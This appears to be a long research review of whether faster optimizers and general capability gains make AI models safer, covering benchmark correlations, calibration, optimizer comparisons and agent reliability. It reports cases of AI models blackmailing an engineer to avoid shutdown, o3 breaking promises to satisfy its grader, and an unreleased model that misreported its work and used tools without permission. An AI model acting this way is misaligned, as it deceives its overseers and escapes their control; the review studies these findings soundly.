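In its 2023 article *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours called the distinction between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and admitted to a somewhat poor record of predicting which research would help with safety. It concluded that speeding up some kinds of capabilities work might reduce risk. But it advised readers against jobs that make it more efficient to train very large models, including through better optimizers and architectures, unless they felt very confident that the company was a force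 for good. It reasoned that faster progress leaves less time to deal with the risks.

The August 2024 rewrite, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, drops the remark about fuzziness and keeps the warning. It also ranks technical work by how much it probably speeds up the arrival of transformative AI. Scaling ranks first, better architectures and algorithms may also matter a lot, and fine-tuning and applications probably matter less. Someone who doesn't know the researchers could apply much of this advice by reading a paper's abstract, because a paper on training large models faster is easy to recognise. The boundary may be vague elsewhere, but 80,000 Hours has never treated optimizer work at AI companies as borderline.

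## Whether more accurate models are more robust and better behaved

The argument that accuracy improves safety depends on the claim that more accurate models are more robust. Researchers have tested this claim, and similar claims about behaviour, on many models. More accurate models seem to make fewer ordinary mistakes, including on many inputs unlike the training data. But greater accuracy gives little protection against attackers, and it doesn't reliably make a model honest or keep it within its instructions.

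### Ranking models by capability and by safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad comparison of safety benchmarks with general capabilities. The study, which Hendrycks co-authored, extends the earlier ImageNet plot from one safety metric to more than twenty.

To measure capability, they collected each language model's scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They rescaled every test to the same average and spread, then combined the 12 scores into one by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then the capabilities score of model i is

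(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number summarises the tests quite well, capturing 70.8% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which were pre-trained but not trained as chatbots. For image classifiers, capability meant accuracy on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues used 63 classifiers with adversarial training to study robustness and 44 ordinary ones to study calibration.

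They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank the same on both lists, except that the second and third swap places. Two models have a d of 1, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Ren and colleagues would call this a *capabilities correlation* of 90%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

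For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treat correlations below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher score always means a safer model.

| As capability rises, safety | Benchmark | What a safer score means | Capabilities correlation |
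|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | ImageNet-A | Labelling difficult natural photographs correctly | 97.9% |
| Rises | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Rises | ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from text that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| Rises | TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Barely changes | CrowS-Pairs | Showing fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Barely changes | Calibration error on MMLU | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
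| Falls | Gradient attacks on images | Resisting tiny, calculated changes to pixels | −41.8% |
| Falls | Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| Falls | Biosecurity | Knowing less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The benchmarks at the top of the table mostly consist of questions with a right answer, so a model that knows more and reasons better scores higher. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which it can do without acting on it. On MACHIAVELLI, which tests how models behave in text adventure games, the correlation was −49.9%. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of moral behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring.

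The biosecurity result is nearly true by definition. The benchmark consists of questions about dangerous biology, and each correct answer counts against the model, so a model with more general knowledge will usually score worse. The result is still relevant to an optimizer that lets models acquire every kind of knowledge with less compute.

ImageNet-A and the gradient attacks both test robustness with pictures that are hard for classifiers, but ImageNet-A is a fixed collection that doesn't change when someone builds a better model. In a gradient attack, the attacker calculates how the loss depends on each pixel and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, much as an optimizer adjusts parameters to lower it. The attacker repeats the calculation for every new model, so a general improvement in accuracy gives the defender no lasting advantage.

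The −41.8% figure comes from 63 classifiers that all had adversarial training, which developers use to make models resist attacks. The more accurate of these classifiers resisted attacks less well, but it doesn't follow that making an ordinary classifier more accurate makes it easier to attack. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, the correlations ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily be chance, so most of the jailbreak results are compatible with no relationship.

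### Two readings of a high correlation

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely tracked capability. They warn that a developer could train a bigger model, report a higher score on one of these benchmarks and present it as progress on safety.

The correlation of 97.9% could also be used to argue that general performance research counts as safety research. If ImageNet-A measures a valuable kind of robustness, the correlation suggests that better training improves it. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They write that when a benchmark captures a real safety property and also tracks capability, the property will probably improve in later models anyway. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist, which is much the same advice that Open Philanthropy gave applicants about incompetent failures.

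It isn't clear that TruthfulQA captures what it is meant to measure. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions just because they know more, and factual questions don't test whether a model is honest.

Researchers also can't infer the effect of any one training method from a correlation across models, because a more capable model usually differs from a weaker one in size, data, developer and amount of safety training. Suppose one company makes weak models and does little safety work, while another makes strong models and does a lot. Pooling their models would produce a positive correlation between capability and safety, even if each company's own models got less safe as they got more capable. To learn what an optimizer does, researchers have to change only the optimizer.

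The models were also early ones, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, which came out before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

### Newer models and newer benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48, excluding four that no longer separated the best models from average ones and four that were too sensitive to answer format. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns held for models released both before and after October 2024.

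One of their examples shows how a better reasoner can look less biased. A popular bias benchmark, BBQ, includes a question about a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often publish no bias result except BBQ with a new model, so a company could report less bias after improving only the model's reasoning.

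Refusal was an exception because refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests did not simply follow capability. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. This makes sense if a model's caution depends mainly on its developer's choice.

Desai and colleagues also found that the way a benchmark scores answers can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge ranked models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. Some of the correlations between safety and capability may therefore reflect a shared scoring method, which could make a benchmark look more or less like a capability test than it is.

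Among agents, the relationship seems less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the general knowledge of up to 22 models with their behavior. Knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When newer models were added, for a total of about 40, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34, but chance could explain both changes.

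They also found an even clearer example of how small samples can mislead. With seven models, there was an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack, and this evidence calls for similar caution. The review also describes a recurring finding across benchmarks that agents often recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway, which fits the distinction between moral knowledge and moral behaviour.

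In Wang and colleagues' results, the developer seemed to matter a good deal. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers often differed in safety, and among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged close to zero. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know why. Differences in safety training are an obvious possible explanation. If that is right, a company's deliberate work on safety has more effect on safety than its models' capability does.

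### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration matters for safety because people use a system's confidence to decide when to check its answers. But a calibration score can easily make a gain in accuracy look like a gain in safety.

One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, its score is

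p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, doesn't depend on the model's confidence and shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 70% | 100% |
| Squared calibration error | 0 | 0.01 |
| Refinement term | 0.21 | 0.09 |
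| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Model B has a better Brier score but worse calibration. Someone using model A knows that about three answers in ten will be wrong and can check the answers. Someone who trusts model B's stated confidence won't check, and so will miss the one answer in ten that is wrong.

Fixing model B's calibration by reducing its confidence from 100% to 90% would lower its Brier score only from 0.10 to 0.09. Raising model A's accuracy to 90%, with confidence to match, would lower its score from 0.21 to 0.09. So a team that wants a better Brier score has more to gain from a better optimizer than from work on calibration.

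Ren and colleagues found roughly this in real models. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy among language models and 98.5% among image classifiers. Calibration error measured on its own had correlations of 20.1% and 15.2%, respectively. The Brier score can still be used to compare two calibration methods on the same model, as long as neither method changes the model's accuracy.

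### Accuracy under distribution shift

The best evidence that accuracy improves robustness comes from research on distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of models on data like their training data and on data that differed from it. The two were strongly correlated in tests on satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and altered versions of two standard image collections.

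An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose that

accuracy under shift = 1.2 × familiar accuracy − 35

with both in percent, and that a better training method raises familiar accuracy from 80% to 90%. Accuracy under shift then rises from 61% to 73%. In the new conditions, the method prevents 12 errors in every 100 decisions, which is a real benefit and one that nobody had to aim for. But the model still makes 27 errors per 100 there, compared with 10 on familiar data, and the gap between the two has narrowed only from 19 points to 17. If robustness means doing well in new conditions, the better method helps a lot. If it means not getting much worse when conditions change, it helps very little.

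The improved model also stays exactly on the line, so it shows no gain under the differential test. Both sides can cite this research, since it supports the claim that accuracy contributes to robustness and also gives researchers a baseline that a robustness method should beat.

The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a collection of tissue samples. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that it can disappear or turn negative when the training data contains errors and the inputs have many irrelevant features. They also proved that a simple linear classifier must have large error under shift in certain conditions of this kind.

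Wrong labels can make a model rely on irrelevant details, like the hospital's marking in the earlier X-ray example. To fit a wrong label, the model has to use some distinguishing feature of the scan other than the disease, which may do little harm until the model is used on scans from another hospital. Medical data often has both wrong labels and irrelevant features, which may help explain the MIT team's results with chest X-rays.

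So a developer can expect general improvements to help under many natural shifts, but can't assume they will help under any particular one. For example, a hospital choosing between two models would still have to test both on its own patients.

### Whether agents become more reliable

Agents raise a similar problem because they carry out long tasks and can do damage along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail.

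They designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For example, if an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at four tasks out of five and always fails at the fifth has a consistency of 1 on every task. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts at each task has a consistency of 0.36. Both agents are 80% accurate, but a company could use the first one safely by keeping it away from the fifth task.

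Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. The separate measures moved in different directions:

- Calibration improved noticeably, and so did compliance with rules, such as checking a customer's identity. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules.
- Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
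- Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.
- On the general tasks, newer models had not become much better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse.

These results are evidence that accuracy alone won't make agents reliable, but the way Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability understates the value of accuracy. If an agent goes from failing half its tasks to failing a tenth of them, a consistency score is designed not to count that improvement, even though it will matter more than consistency to many users. The argument for measuring reliability separately is strongest when an agent works without supervision and even a rare failure could be serious.

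The improvements in calibration and rule-following aren't clear evidence for general training methods either. Rabanser and colleagues think the uneven progress suggests that developers deliberately worked on those two. They are also cautious about generalizing their results, because they used only two benchmarks, one agent setup for each, and a language model to judge violations. They didn't test attacks.

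### Reward-seeking during training

Comparing different models can't separate the effects of capability from those of everything else that varies between them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, avoided part of this problem by comparing saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. The copies came from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

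In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. It may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both tendencies produce the same behavior, much as the goals of getting the coin and running to the right did in the coin experiment.

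To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents that changed what it believed about the grader. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
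|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late copy believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke the promise less often than the early copy did, so it had become more sensitive to the grader rather than simply more dishonest. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 other coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little.

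This is a serious problem for the view that better training makes models safer in general. Training that improved the model's performance also seems to have made its good behaviour depend more on what it predicted would be rewarded. This dependence casts doubt on good results from safety tests, since a model that optimizes for a grader's approval may behave well whenever it predicts that it is being graded. The benchmark comparisons by Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues could also be affected, especially for newer models.

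But this was a single training run, and the developers of a released model would normally add safety training. The experiment also can't show that capability itself leads to reward-seeking, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for satisfying a grader, and a new architecture that made pre-training more efficient would not. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary version of an open OpenAI model with one that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the one trained to cheat, so what the training rewards matters a lot.

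### How far alignment training carries over

If general training doesn't produce good behaviour, developers have to teach it, and they can't cover every situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined how far such teaching carries over to new situations. Earlier research had found that in fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

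Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough for models used mostly for chatting but didn't carry over well to agents that used tools. This was a failure of behaviour, rather than accuracy, under distribution shift, and the models' greater general ability hadn't prevented it.

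The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

The researchers also tried examples in which a user had an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these worked about as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the other kind. That is a 28-fold gain in data efficiency on this one measure, and it came from what the examples taught rather than from a change to the optimizer or the architecture. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose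 to 19%.

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader, automated check of its behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved broader behaviour less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, which a developer looking only at the blackmail score would have missed.

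These experiments give some support to Sutskever's idea that values are a matter of generalization, since Claude applied what it had learned from giving advice to situations where it had to act. But the researchers compared different training examples on the same models, so they didn't test whether a model that learned more efficiently in general would have drawn the right lesson from the less useful examples.

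### A more capable model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more capable than its predecessors and in some ways less safe. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

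Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it wouldn't release the model.

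Some of this may result directly from the training that made the model useful. An agent that stops to ask permission finishes fewer tasks without help, so training that rewards finishing could easily make it ask less often. The same training might also teach it to report success when it had failed, if the grader couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI hasn't established that either happened, and one model isn't enough to show how often behaviour gets worse as capability improves. Still, a leading company improved a model's general performance and ended up with worse behaviour than before, in areas it was already testing.

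## What new optimizers, architectures and cheaper training change besides performance

OpenAI presumably changed several things between GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor, so researchers can't learn from the scrapped release what any one training method does. To find that out, they have to keep the data and architecture the same and change only the method. Several teams have done this with optimizers, mostly in small models, and their results bear on whether two equally accurate models can differ in ways that matter for safety. A cheaper method also changes who can afford to train a model, which could affect safety even if the finished model is the same.

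### How equally accurate models come to differ

Suppose a network has to reproduce any picture it receives, but its training set contains only one picture. It can get a perfect training score either by copying its input or by ignoring the input and always producing the training picture. *Identity Crisis* (2019) studied networks in this situation. Different optimizers led to solutions that all fitted the training data but did very different things with new pictures.

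Realistic training sets rule out more solutions but still leave many available to a large network. For example, the X-ray model that relies on a hospital's marking can score as well on held-out scans from that hospital as a model that relies on signs of disease.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the routes optimizers take among the many low points of a network's loss. They think researchers have focused too much on speed and could design optimizers to give models particular properties.

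### Muon on damaged inputs

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* describes a fairly careful comparison. The researchers trained two image classifiers and two language models (124 million and 354 million parameters). They kept the architecture, data and amount of training the same, and tuned each optimizer separately. They tested the classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, and the language models on text full of typing errors.

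Muon had the best average result for all four models. The exceptions were on the smaller classifier, where SGD (gradient descent on random batches of the data) did slightly better with blurred and digitally distorted pictures.

But the comparison gave Muon and Adam the same training budget without matching the models' accuracy. Muon often produces a better model on a given budget, and a better model usually handles damaged inputs better too, so some of Muon's advantage may simply reflect higher accuracy. A fairer test for safety purposes would train the Adam model for longer, until both models were equally accurate on clean inputs, and then compare them on damaged ones.

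The paper also contains a theorem that compares models at equal training loss, which avoids this problem. It is about the *margin*, the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the closest wrong one. A larger margin means that it takes more disturbance to change the answer. With the usual loss for classifiers, an example's loss is

ln(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−c))

where a, b and c are the right answer's leads over three wrong ones. Two models can have the same loss and very different margins, as these invented numbers show.

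| | Lead over 1st rival | Lead over 2nd rival | Lead over 3rd rival | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 0.94 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

Model B separates a beagle clearly from a car or a teapot but barely from a golden retriever. In the theorem, classes come in families of similar classes, like these dog breeds. Gradient descent and Adam make more progress on the differences between families than on the differences within them, while Muon learns the two more evenly. At equal loss, Muon therefore has the larger average margin.

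The proof covers only a one-layer classifier with idealised inputs and no momentum, and the advantage over gradient descent may disappear when the loss is extremely small. The effect in a real network was modest. In the final layer of the larger classifier, the average margin on damaged pictures was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

### What Muon can miss

Learning everything evenly has a drawback. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) gave a small network a task that it could solve either by finding a general rule or by memorising cases. The network had to turn the numbers 1 to 4 into four fixed outputs. It received the numbers in seven codes and gave its answers through seven channels, which makes 49 combinations. The researchers trained it on only 14 of them.

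The network trained with SGD gave the right answers for the 35 combinations it had never encountered, while the one trained with a simplified version of Muon mostly failed on them. Both had fitted the training data perfectly, so the training loss didn't reveal the difference.

Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the optimizers learn patterns. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones later, so it passes through simple solutions before reaching complicated ones. Simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once, which is faster, but it can skip the simple solution that would have worked on the unseen cases.

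They also tested what happens when the simple pattern is the wrong one. They added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position gave away the answer, much like the hospital's marking on an X-ray. They then measured how accurately the networks read digits without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit itself was the stronger pattern. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned to rely on it and Muon did better.

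So neither optimizer protects against misleading cues in general. Choosing the safer one requires knowing how conspicuous the cue is, and anyone who knew that could probably remove the cue from the data.

Batch size also matters. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that a network trained with simplified Muon learns patterns at the same time when each step uses the whole dataset, but learns the stronger ones first when each step uses a small random batch. The small-batch result may make the concern less serious, although Dragutinović and colleagues also trained in batches and their network still memorised its cases.

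Large developers, however, have reasons to want big batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. If developers choose Muon partly for this reason, they may use it at the batch sizes where it is least likely to find simple solutions. This is only a guess, because what counts as a small batch depends on the model and the data, and none of these experiments measured harmful behaviour.

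### What later training erases

Developers usually add safety training after pre-training, and customers may then fine-tune the model again. Whether the safety training lasts depends partly on how much the model forgets when it learns something new.

Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, teaching them two digits at a time. All the networks got worse at the digits they had learned earlier, but the decline was much sharper with Adam than with Shampoo, an optimizer that partly accounts for how parameters affect one another. Lowering Adam's step size didn't fix this.

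*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a language model forgets less if developers fine-tune it with the same optimizer they used for pre-training. When the researchers used the same optimizer for both stages of training GPT-2, Muon gave a clearly better balance of learning and forgetting than AdamW on general instructions, a slightly better one on code, and a slightly worse one on mathematics.

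This could help a company that fine-tunes a model with public weights, if the original developer says which optimizer it used. But the results come from ordinary language tasks, so they don't show whether a refusal to help with weapons survives fine-tuning in the same way as general language skill.

Training length can affect behaviour more than any of this. Earlier researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then expressed willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated topics, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies of models saved at different stages of such fine-tuning. The models mastered the coding task before becoming misaligned, so developers could often stop training in between. In the remaining cases, stopping at 75–87% of the progress on the task still left the model aligned.

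That is good evidence that models with similar performance on a task can differ greatly in safety. The safer copy was also cheaper to train, since it took fewer steps. But developers would get that saving by checking the model's behaviour during training and stopping early, and a faster optimizer doesn't replace those checks.

### Gradient methods that target a failure

Muon's inventors wanted faster training, and any effect on robustness is a by-product. Other researchers have changed gradient descent to prevent a particular failure, though the change often reduces accuracy.

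One such method is worst-group training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which each group of examples counts in proportion to its size:

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Here L₁ is the loss on the first group and p₁ is that group's share of the data. Worst-group training instead minimises

max(L₁, L₂, …)

Suppose the hospital's marking agrees with the diagnosis on 95% of X-rays and is misleading on the other 5%. Model A relies on the marking, and model B relies mostly on the lungs.

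| | Loss where the marking is right (95%) | Loss where it misleads (5%) | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training prefers model A, and worst-group training prefers model B, which is also the one a patient with a misleading scan would want.

The training program keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(c × the group's loss), where c is a constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and c is 1, one update at model A's losses gives the misleading scans a weight of 0.80, although they are a twentieth of the data.

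The method works only if someone has identified and labelled the groups beforehand. Developers also have to keep a large network from memorising its training data, for example by stopping training early. If the network memorises every example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and the maximum is no more informative than the average.

Differentially private training prevents another failure, in which a model reveals something about a person whose records were in its training data. The guarantee compares a dataset D with a dataset D′ that differs only in one person's record. For any set S of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

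P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With an ε of 0.1 and a negligible δ, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. To achieve this with gradient descent, the training program computes a gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total before updating the parameters.

The noise usually lowers accuracy, and shortening the gradients can particularly hurt performance on unusual patients, who tend to produce long gradients because the model is bad at them. Private training limits how much the model learns from these patients, while worst-group training tries to make it learn more from them. A hospital that wanted both privacy and good performance on rare cases might therefore have to give up some of one to get more of the other, so calling either method "safer training" would be unclear without saying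 in what respect it is safer.

Gradient routing confines what a model learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. A simple form of the update, for the parameters θ in region r and a training example x, is

θ ← θ − η · m(r, x) · gradient

where η is the step size and m is a mask that developers set to 1 if region r may learn from x and to 0 if it may not. For example, texts on dangerous biology might update only one small region. After training, the developers delete that region, and the knowledge should go with it.

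The method may also work with imperfect labels. Once the chosen region predicts dangerous texts well, an unlabelled text of the same kind produces only a small error, so the rest of the network learns less from it. It is uncertain whether this holds for the largest models, because they may spread related knowledge across many regions, and deleting one could also remove useful knowledge of biology.

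All of these are variants of gradient descent, so by technique alone they belong in the same category as Muon. But their designers started with a failure they could describe, and they judge success by whether that failure becomes less frequent.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 became more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they couldn't tell from a single training run which features of the training were responsible.

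In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a mathematical framework that describes which pressures in training make a trait more common, and how strong those pressures are. They checked it against measurements from actual training. The framework predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since every environment has a grader.

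If a training run rewards 1,000 successful attempts spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one environment can get at most 100 rewards. With 100 environments, it can get at most 10. The strategy of working out what the grader will accept can get all 1,000 in either case. This rough illustration of the prediction leaves out a lot, including honest skills that also carry over between environments, such as careful planning.

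*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start of training, as long as the training is varied enough. When the initial rarity of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, and then ten times rarer again, the variety needed for it to dominate is multiplied by about the same factor each time.

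Training on varied environments is also a standard remedy for bad generalization. In the coin experiment, moving the coin in some levels helped because it separated the intended goal from the unintended one. But variety doesn't separate doing the task from getting a high score if the same grading errors appear in every environment. Developers would have to vary or correct the grading too, and researchers working on general performance have no particular reason to do that when scores are already rising.

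There is still little evidence about real models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo's training may have been less varied than o3's, which would fit the prediction, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3.

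### How much computation a new optimizer saves

An optimizer that makes training cheaper would affect safety even if it left the model's behaviour unchanged. The size of that effect depends first on how much the optimizer saves when training large models, and estimates of those savings have changed since 2025.

In 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best speedups over AdamW shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They attributed many claims of larger speedups to weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe for a small AdamW model could make training up to twice as fast.

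Later work suggests that the speedup doesn't have to decline in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimizers have a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to weight decay, the usual practice of shrinking the parameters a little at every step. They instead hold the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update constant. With this change, Muon kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and the gain grew with longer training.

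The numbers are less exact for larger models. The modified Muon also beat AdamW in a model with 8 billion parameters, but Wen, Dang and colleagues chose the settings for both by hand. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports consistent gains over AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. A good new optimizer probably gives a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times, saving roughly 9–29% of the computation, though small teams may benefit less. Akhtar and colleagues estimated how much a team loses if it can try only one randomly chosen configuration. In their summary of the validation results, the expected loss was 13.66% with Muon and 7.52% with AdamW.

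### Cheaper experiments and stricter filtering

Some safety research requires training a model from scratch. A group with enough compute for ten such runs could do thirteen with an optimizer that is 1.3 times as fast. This helps most when compute is the bottleneck, as it is in many university groups, and much less when a group lacks ideas, staff or access to the strongest models.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a safety method that needs full training runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used a multi-stage filter to remove text relevant to biological threats from some models' training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the finished models on such text.

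The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this on 300 million tokens. They resisted all but one of the attacks better than the alternatives did. The alternatives included circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened that safeguard, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave still stronger protection. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool.

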